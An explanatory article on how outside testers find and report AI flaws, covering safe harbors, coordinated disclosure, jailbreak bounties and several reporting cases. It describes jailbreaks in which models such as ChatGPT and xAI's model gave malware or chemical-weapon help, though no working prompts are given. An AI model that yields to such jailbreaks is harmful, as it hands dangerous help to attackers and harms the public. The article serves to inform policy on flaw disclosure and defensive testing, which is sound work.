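# Risks of protecting and publishing independent AI flaw findings

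## What flaw findings, safe harbors and coordinated disclosure are

An AI flaw finding is a discovery that an AI system can behave in a way it should not, for example by giving help that its developer meant it to refuse. Many findings come from people outside the company that built the system, who have to decide whom to tell. According to heise online's *ChatGPT* article, freelance security researcher David Kuszmar found in November 2024 that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT would give instructions its safeguards were meant to block, including help with writing malicious software. He contacted OpenAI, which pointed him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform where companies collect reports of security bugs. US authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest. He then went to journalists at the news site BleepingComputer, who got the same result and approached OpenAI with him, again without success. OpenAI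 engaged only after he turned to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security problems to whoever can fix them. The flaw still worked with small changes after OpenAI replied.

Kuszmar had other options at every step. Telling only the developer kept the technique away from people who might misuse it, but he made no progress that way. Publishing everything at once would have warned the public but also given those people the technique. He could also have said nothing, without losing anything himself, and left the flaw for someone else to find. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which option a tester should choose, and about whether companies should promise not to punish people for looking for flaws.

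### Flaws and jailbreaks

The term "flaw" comes from an older one in software security, "vulnerability", which CERT/CC defines as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone break a written or unwritten security policy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) applies that definition to machine learning. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) widens it, so that a flaw may also break a policy on safety or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been hurt. An event in which a flaw does hurt someone is called an incident.

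The wider word "flaw" is useful for cases like one that McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) discuss in *To Err is AI*. Lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a language model had made up. Nobody had attacked the model, but the lawyers, their clients and the court were all harmed. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such a case just reflects the system's known error rate or is a sign of a deeper problem.

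At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote 200 flaw reports. A model that sometimes fails will eventually produce a bad answer, so one bad answer proves little. The judges therefore settled on paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of systematic failure. At the end of the first day, they stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks because participants could produce them in bulk.

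A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and most of the argument over publication is about jailbreaks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts them by reach in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors, so that one technique might get help with almost any kind of cyberattack. Some narrow jailbreaks do no harm because they unblock only requests that are probably innocent but that developers deliberately set their filters to refuse. People disagree about how serious the cases in between are.

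### Legal and technical safe harbors

An independent tester is someone outside the developer who examines an AI system, with or without the developer's permission. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) places evaluators on a spectrum from the developer's own staff, through contractors, to people with no contract. Evaluators with no contract are the most independent but the least protected.

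In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the terms of service of seven major AI companies and found that rules meant to deter misuse also forbade much safety research, including jailbreaking. A company could close an independent tester's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and it could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Testers worry partly because it is unclear how far either law applies to an unusual prompt typed into a chatbot.

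Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to testers who act in good faith and follow the company's published rules. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue or threaten them. A technical safe harbor is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, to hear appeals, and to restore accounts suspended by mistake. Testers have reason to want both, because a company that never sues anyone can still end a research project by closing the account it runs on.

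Good faith means, roughly, testing to improve safety while taking care to avoid harm, though its exact limits are disputed. Even a generous safe harbor binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. If a third party sues, the 2024 model wording commits the company only to make known that the research was done in good faith. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, announced a standard safe harbor for AI testing in January 2026 and offers it alongside a separate statement for conventional security research.

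### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Software security researchers debated how to disclose flaws before AI researchers did. On November 2, 1988, a self-spreading program called the Morris worm crippled the network that preceded today's internet, so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Twelve days later, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon set up the first computer emergency response team, now known as CERT/CC. William Scherlis, one of the two officials who had led the response to the worm, said in the *Communications of the ACM* article "Computer Security" that the team was meant to be a venue where institutions could safely share what they might not want to make public.

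In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) recalls that software companies used to ignore the flaws researchers reported to them privately, and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced that a bug existed but held back the details, companies called it theoretical. Schneier gives an economic explanation, which is that a bug harms users far more than the company that sold the software, until bad publicity harms the company too. Researchers therefore turned to full disclosure, the practice of publishing every detail. Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, became the main outlet for full disclosure and published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded.

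Vendors and some researchers then worked out a compromise they called responsible disclosure, in which the researcher gives the vendor a head start before publishing. CERT/CC considers the word "responsible" too vague, and its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes this practice from coordinated disclosure. Under responsible disclosure the reporter sets a timetable and expects the vendor to keep to it, while under coordinated disclosure the two negotiate one, sometimes through a third party. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces the process to two questions that a finder keeps asking until nothing is left to do: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell?

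The embargo is the time between the private notice and publication. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted to Bugtraq in October 2000, announced that CERT/CC would publish the vulnerabilities it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the embargo at 45 days. The embargo is shorter if there is evidence that attackers are already using the bug, and longer if the repair requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC also reserves the right not to publish. Elsewhere the usual embargo is 90 days.

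Schneier thinks the head start works only because publication remains a threat. He is also arguing for full disclosure, so his history deserves some caution. But CERT/CC, which holds a middle position, defends its deadline on similar grounds. It says that without a dependable route to responsible publication, people who find bugs often feel they must go public to make the vendor act.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

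How much of this carries over to AI is an open question. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe one view that little needs to change, because a command that makes a system leak private data is a security failure whether it exploits a database or a language model. The policies of the 264 AI vendors they studied fit that view only partly. Over a third of the vendors had no channel for reports. Among the policies that addressed AI, 91% accepted reports of breaches of ordinary security goals, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that AI needs its own structured disclosure process that borrows from software practice and also covers flaws other than security ones.

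The strongest case for treating AI separately concerns repair. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines behind a software bug and rewrite them. A language model has no such lines, so its developer responds to a jailbreak by training the model further or placing a separate filter around it. When Anthropic responded to a reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one had. Anthropic said that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it suspected that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" may therefore have no clear end date.

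The developer of a hosted model runs it on its own servers, so it can deploy a better filter to every user at once, while makers of installed software must wait for customers to update. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot recall or patch the copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one of them will keep working.

A flaw report may need to reach several companies, because many products run on the same underlying model and inherit its weaknesses. Models that different companies built separately can share weaknesses too. Longpre and Appel note that flaws often transfer between similar systems, and in April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that affected "various GPT services". Yet a finder commonly tells only one company, and a 2026 survey of reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues found little evidence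 that developers pass reports on to competitors. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the same problem from the coordinators' side. If the finder or the first company then publishes the flaw, the other affected companies learn of it at the same time as the public.

Software also has shared components, but a component normally has a maintainer who can issue the repair. CERT/CC has handled an AI case where nobody could do this. It had warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent (a standard way of adjusting a model step by step) were open to inputs that make them misclassify. The inventors of the method had not deployed the systems at risk, and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products used the method.

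Finally, the evidence itself can be dangerous. To prove a software bug, a researcher may hand over code that exploits it, but that code becomes much less dangerous once users install the patch. If a model explains how to make a weapon, the explanation is the proof of the flaw, and it remains just as useful to a reader after the model is fixed. This makes it an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Sometimes the law forbids even keeping the proof. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a tester who saves the output or sends it to the developer may commit a crime, and few of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave any guidance on this. In less extreme cases, a tester can describe the failure without sharing the output, but the developer then has less information to help reproduce it.

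### Protection and publication

A company can protect a tester completely and still keep the finding secret. Contractors who test under a non-disclosure agreement have the company's permission, so they have little reason to fear a lawsuit for testing, but they may never be free to describe what they found. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effect of such an agreement before they report anything. A safe harbor can also require confidentiality, though usually for a limited time. Under the model rules that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024, the tester keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, and does not release them at all if doing so would break the law.

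Findings can also be published without protecting the person who made them. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote that 2024 proposal, helped publish evidence that the image generator Midjourney reproduced existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, but the findings still came out. CERT/CC's 45-day rule likewise gets a finding published but doesn't cover how the vendor treats the person who reported it, though CERT/CC will withhold the reporter's name from the vendor on request. People who test open-weight models on their own machines have no account to lose, which helps explain why so much early research used Meta's downloadable Llama models. But Meta had reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, and could withdraw a researcher's license.

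Whether to protect testers and whether to publish their findings become linked questions when a company protects only testers who agree to stay silent. Those who agree give up the threat of publication, which, according to Schneier, is what gets vendors to act. Testers who refuse can still threaten to publish but may lose their accounts. A rule can also settle the two questions separately, by protecting everyone who tests within its limits and deciding about publication one finding at a time. Under such a rule, someone who caught a chatbot inventing court cases might publish the next morning, while someone who got it to help with a biological weapon would have the same protection but tell only those able to act on the finding.

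## The case for protecting testers and publishing what they find

People who want companies to protect independent testers argue that developers miss flaws in their own models, and that usage terms forbid the testing outsiders would need to do to find some of them. Testers who fear a ban or a lawsuit avoid the riskiest subjects or keep quiet about what they learn, while attackers ignore the terms. The flaws stay in products that millions of people use, without the users or their governments knowing. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, eight of the researchers behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal wrote that without protection "non-malicious actors are discouraged from investigating vulnerabilities exploited by malicious actors."

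The claim that developers miss flaws is the easiest part of the case to support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that used already public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments and has found universal jailbreaks in models from every leading developer.

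Longpre and colleagues gave two reasons in 2024 why in-house testing falls short. A company's safety staff may be too few and too alike to anticipate how people worldwide will use its product, and the company has an interest in the result. The researchers quoted a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and about a dozen other groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework."

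### Terms, bans and lawsuits

The 2024 proposal was based on a comparison of seven systems: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. For each one, Longpre and colleagues checked how deeply outsiders could examine the model and whether the company ran a researcher program, paid for bug reports or promised not to sue. They also checked how the company treated accounts it suspected of breaking the rules.

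No company did well on every measure. Only OpenAI and Meta let outsiders see more than a model's final outputs. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users some justification when they enforced their rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors, but these mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if testers reported the harmful outputs, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research after it saw an early draft of the proposal.

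Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check them. A suspended tester could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company might also block their credit card and email address. However, Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

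As of 2024, their evidence for the fear of being sued was weaker than for the fear of losing an account. Companies had used computer-crime and copyright law against conventional security researchers. Their evidence for AI included OpenAI's attempt to have a *New York Times* lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking, but OpenAI was defending itself in a copyright case, not suing a safety tester. Midjourney's terms did threaten users who knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." A tester checking whether the model copies artists' work might well worry about that.

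An open letter accompanied the proposal in March 2024 and asked companies for legal and technical safe harbors. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) report in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed it. They note that many prominent AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities," but they call the follow-through uneven. Anthropic had started paying for reports of universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, but none of the seven companies the researchers examined offered comprehensive protection at the time.

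### Why findings go unreported

Longpre et al. reported, based on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that fear changes what testers do. Some researchers waited for someone else to go first and then copied that person's practices. Some chose milder subjects than the ones they thought important, for example by testing text when images would have been more disturbing. Others shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which meant that fewer people could reproduce the work and the public learned of it late.

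These are informal impressions from people who want the rules changed, and Longpre and colleagues call the sample imperfect. Everyone in it had chosen to do safety research, so it left out anyone the terms had scared off entirely. Because of that gap, the problem could be worse than they describe, but nobody can say how large it is. They also wrote that their proposal needed fuller engagement with counterarguments and more empirical study of the trade-offs.

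A year later, in March 2025, a larger group of 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy returned to the subject with *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, many researchers never report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection and partly because they often do not know what counts as a reportable flaw, when to report it or who should receive it.

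Many companies accept flaw reports only by email, so testers have no good way to stay anonymous or track the fix. Companies that pay for reports about AI systems often pay only for security flaws, so someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice may have no program to report it to. Terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can also deter testers if a company interprets them broadly.

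A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, so it helps testers who are afraid of legal action, but it doesn't give them a working address to send their findings to.

### Where a jailbreak report goes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe that second problem as of August 2026. Both are testers, so they know the reporting channels firsthand and would benefit from better ones. By their count, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies handle jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programs, which pay for findings but require testers to be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programs they have.

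Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that reports should come through tools inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of those tools. A thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content produced no acknowledgment, and a legal complaint form warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe a technique rather than one bad answer.

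They also dispute Google's premise, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one in which a model generates many variations on a reported attack and the company trains a filter on them. Anthropic aims to reinforce its filters within days to weeks. It found that the method substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but was less effective against dissimilar ones. So a single report can be useful even if jailbreaks in general remain unsolved.

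xAI's bounty program directed people with model problems to a safety email address. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else. The essay includes no comment from xAI, and one unanswered message cannot show how the company treats reports in general. But he had used the address the company gave, for a finding about as serious as any a tester could bring.

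Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers can have a legal motive for not answering flaw reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents a risk may be creating evidence for a later negligence suit against it, which gives it a reason not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that this happened at xAI, and an understaffed safety team could also explain the company's silence.

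When a company does respond, it usually decides for itself how serious the finding is. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack, which gives them an incentive to rate flaws as minor. They often use unpublished criteria, and a flaw in the top category at one company may be rated minor at another. Gleave finds that developers contest his organization's severity ratings, set repair schedules alone and do not guarantee that they will act, even though the organization has contacts at many of them and works for several. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has asked for criticism of its own attempt at one.

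Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programs, or unwilling to accept their terms, has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that draws out information about biological threats. The form does not settle who grades the report or what the tester may say afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise a newer Anthropic channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Testers who use it can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and covers only one model. They attribute it to pressure from the US government, not to any difference in the danger.

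### Leaks and black markets

Supporters of protection also argue that closed channels fail to keep findings secret. A tester who cannot report a jailbreak on acceptable terms may post it online or sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many people who find jailbreaks already publish them on X. They quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

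Anthropic, which restricts disclosure, accepts part of this reasoning. It wrote that its bounty would encourage people to report jailbreaks "that might otherwise have been unreported, sold, or otherwise shared," and that it was working with outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. Neither Anthropic, in that document, nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave name a tester who sold a jailbreak after failing to find a legitimate buyer or recipient. It is reasonable to worry that frustrated testers will sell jailbreaks, but there is little public evidence that they do.

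Barton-Cooper and Gleave take their example of leaks from conventional software. In April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched flaws in Microsoft's Windows, each with working attack code, and had released six by late May. Microsoft said in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that the researcher had not given it the details beforehand, and called such releases "never justifiable." According to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*, attackers had used the first three flaws in real intrusions. The other three were still unpatched at that point, with no confirmed attacks.

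The researcher accused Microsoft of deleting their reporting account, withholding payments and removing their name from a published advisory. Nobody has verified these complaints. A Microsoft spokesperson told CPO Magazine, in a statement it printed, that the company does not remove such accounts and could not confirm which one the researcher meant. But SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reported that Microsoft had disabled the researcher's accounts on the reporting portal and on GitHub, its code-sharing site. The researcher wrote, "I could have made some insane cash selling this," but said they cared more about the campaign against Microsoft.

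Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the episode as what happens when companies overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments. But Microsoft's remark that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep "bringing cases," which many researchers took as a threat, cannot have caused the six releases, because it came after all of them, on May 27. Microsoft may have broken earlier commitments, but the complaints that it did are unverified. Microsoft also had a public reporting portal and paid bounties, so the problem was that one researcher no longer trusted an existing channel, which is a different kind of failure from xAI's silence.

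The aftermath also supports their argument. Microsoft said on June 1 that it had "no intention to pursue action" against people who conduct or publish security research, and admitted that "some interactions have fallen short," according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. Nightmare Eclipse said that by then other researchers had made contact and some had handed over flaws they had found. If that is true, the dispute led people who might have reported flaws to Microsoft to give them to a leaker instead.

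The campaign continued after Microsoft softened its tone. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted a tenth release in August. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) identified the leaker as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) reported another release in November. A former employee with a personal grievance is an unusual tester, and better reporting rules might not have stopped him. Other researchers have complained about Microsoft without doing anything similar. The Record lists several, including a Check Point researcher who said the company had patched his bug without telling him and that coordinated disclosure "can't be just one-sided."

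Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, thought the leaks were less than ideal but wrote that "non-disclosure is far worse." She blamed vendors' threats for driving researchers to it. In her view, the greater harm from threats is that some findings are never disclosed, and those can't be counted from news stories.

### Testing by invitation

Companies can reply that they already invite outsiders to attack their models, so other testers don't need protection. In one such test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a prototype Anthropic filter and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic reported that by May 2025 its bounty and other attack testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had found fixes for them.

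Inviting outside testers addresses much of the argument. In the areas a company chooses to examine, these testers find flaws, and the company learns of them before the public does and can fix them without anyone publishing the technique. This also weakens the claim that unpublished flaws stay unfixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not want full publication either. They think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed, and want testers to be able to describe their work in general terms afterwards.

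Invited testing does less to broaden who can look for flaws and which flaws they can look for. Anthropic's ongoing bounty focuses on universal jailbreaks that defeat one system of filters, which leaves out most of the flaws that 34 authors worried about in 2025. Companies also choose the testers. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that researcher programs often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a Summer 2026 index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, partly because of "little external input."

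Governments and users see only what the company and its testers are free to release. A company also has little reason to invite a test that could embarrass it or help someone sue; Midjourney, for example, had not asked for Reid Southen's findings.

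## The case for confidentiality and for testing only with permission

Some AI companies want to approve testers in advance and keep their findings confidential. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but it is a serious one. Companies have reason to require permission because they cannot tell a tester from an attacker by their prompts. If a company promises not to act against anyone who is testing, attackers can claim the same protection, which weakens the enforcement that deters misuse. Companies have reason to want confidentiality because they may be unable to fix a flaw before the tester publishes it, and nobody can undo the harm if a dangerous finding leaks.

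### Telling testers from attackers

Someone testing whether a model would help build a biological weapon has to ask it for that help, just as an attacker would. The company can see the person's prompts and account history, but not what they will do with an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company handles this uncertainty with Astra, a model it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI also expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work. A tester who tries one way after another to get past a filter without telling OpenAI what they are doing could easily end up in the higher-risk group.

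A company could get around the problem by vetting the person instead of relying on the prompt. Anthropic lets some users work with models that lack its usual filters on weapons-related content, but its staff first check by hand whether the user's organization is legitimate, whether the user complies with Anthropic's policies and how well they protect information. A company could require the same checks before it allows jailbreak testing. They take time and probably favor people at established institutions, but the company can learn things about the tester from them that it can't learn from a prompt.

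Enforcement matters because finding a jailbreak usually takes many attempts, and a ban interrupts them. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays for reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans (OpenAI, 2026), so the company evidently thinks bans are worth defending. If a company promised never to suspend a good-faith tester, attackers would claim to be testing in good faith. The company would then have to leave each account open while it investigated, or suspend the account and risk breaking its promise.

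This argument works well against a promise that covers anyone who claims to be testing, but less well against the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, which covered only testers who followed published rules. Under that proposal a company could still suspend an account that looked dangerous and restore it after an appeal. *Path to Astra* doesn't report how many attackers OpenAI's bans stop, so it's hard to say how much a narrow safe harbor would weaken deterrence.

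### Flaws without a final fix

The case for secrecy is partly mathematical. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the model disregard them. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which showed that a mathematical theory built from a finite set of axioms is either incomplete or contradictory, and that adding axioms doesn't fix this. Similarly, adding guardrails still leaves some other prompt that gets past them.

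So a company can't promise that an embargo will end with a model nobody can jailbreak. But it may be able to block the particular jailbreak a tester reported, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and an embargo could reasonably end there. Vassilev's proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts, and he recommends constantly testing models with attacks, updating them after each discovery, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He wants to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources."

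Both sides can appeal to the goal of making jailbreaks harder for attackers. Publishing a working jailbreak lets anyone who reads it use it with almost no effort, which favors secrecy. But if companies allow only a few testers, they will find fewer of the remaining jailbreaks before attackers do, which favors letting more people test.

The argument from irreversible harm is stronger. A tester can't undo publishing a finding too early, whereas a company that has kept one secret for too long can still publish it later. When nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, waiting keeps both options open. This matters most for findings about biological weapons, where even a small chance of helping a capable attacker could outweigh a large benefit to the public, and much less for flaws such as a chatbot inventing court cases.

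Waiting to disclose a flaw can also lead to irreversible harm. An attacker might find the same jailbreak independently and use it on the model of a second company that never heard about the first report. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to keep a dangerous technique from the public, but not from other developers whose models share the weakness.

### The biological bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic apply this reasoning most fully in their bounties for biological jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) made its program permanent in July, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

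OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who takes part in their bounty programs. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. For its April 2026 round, it also invited people from a list of vetted testers (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and admits successful applicants through HackerOne. Its earlier bounty for flaws in its released models was invitation-only until August 2024, when it began accepting applications.

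The companies set a fixed challenge so that they can compare results. In OpenAI's April round, a tester had to find one prompt that got answers to all five of its biological safety questions without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full reward, which was $25,000 at the time, though OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. Anthropic also gives its testers a set of harmful biological questions and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. It grades the answers using an internal guide and reserves the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion."

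Everyone admitted to either program must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under OpenAI's April terms, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications." Anthropic's testers may say that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's express permission to reveal the test questions, details of the filters and models, who else took part, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones."

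Neither company's public terms specify when testers' duty of silence ends, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programs as imposing indefinite secrecy. Anthropic itself, however, may indefinitely use, store, share or publish the data that testers submit for safety research, model development and related purposes.

OpenAI pays less for a universal biological jailbreak than its maximum for ordinary security bugs. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical bug can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. The base reward for most critical bugs in OpenAI's core products is at most $30,000, so the jailbreak still pays more than many serious software flaws.

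### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability program, for reasons largely unrelated to secrecy. Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave three in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so blocking them all may be infeasible.

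Duplicates are a real problem for anyone paying rewards. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker. It makes sense for a chatbot that insults the person who tricked it, but if a model gives someone instructions for a weapon, the possible victims are outside the session. A report of one jailbreak may also still be useful even if many others are possible, particularly if the company can use it to block similar attacks.

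Google's separate AI reward program, started in October 2025, still excluded jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company did not think a reward program was "the right format for addressing content-related issues." Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google wanted people to use its in-product feedback tools because they record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that its safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and plan long-term training across the whole model.

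This argument has some merit. Brown and Jaycox describe reports that Google's staff could not reproduce even with a clear video, because the model had changed or the failure might happen only once in a hundred tries. But Google could collect the same details through a form that also let testers describe their technique. OpenAI has similar doubts about public bounties for jailbreaks. Its open safety bounty excludes them, though it may consider other flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps." OpenAI sends biological jailbreaks to its private program, where it can set the questions and choose the testers.

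### What secrecy buys and what it costs

A confidential report gives the developer time to respond before other people can copy the technique. A developer may want a few weeks to test a filter before the technique becomes public, even without knowing how often people misuse published jailbreaks.

Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to share material with testers. In a May 2025 testing round, Anthropic let participants attack filters it had not yet deployed publicly. It gives people in its current program free access to a version of its most advanced model with the latest filters, and to the harmful questions it uses for grading. Anthropic would have good reason to withhold the questions and unreleased filters from anyone who might publish them, and testers would then learn less about the defenses.

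Companies may also be franker with one another in private. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee about a private channel for sharing information on capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry-supported nonprofit that Meserole runs, operates the channel for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law, and on when sensitive information they volunteer to the government might become public. Companies have reason to volunteer less information if they fear it will become public.

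The main drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot check the company's judgment. If a tester thinks Anthropic has graded a jailbreak too low, the NDA prevents them from publishing the evidence, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Hacker News users made a similar complaint about OpenAI's biology bounty, saying that testers who had signed an NDA would have no recourse if the company rejected their work.

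*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. It was also possible that too few people knew about the program, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The post could not establish which explanation was right because OpenAI had not published what it accepted and rejected.

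A tester may also be unable to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs do not clearly permit a tester to report a universal jailbreak to a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The company that received the report could pass it on, and six companies can do so through the Frontier Model Forum, but the arrangement is voluntary and xAI is not a member. A tester who knows that a jailbreak works on the model of a company outside the forum may have to ask permission before warning that company.

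Secrecy leaves governments and users without a public record of how often testers break the safeguards, how serious the failures are, or how long repairs take. A company can publish those figures itself, but readers have to trust its choice of what to include.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

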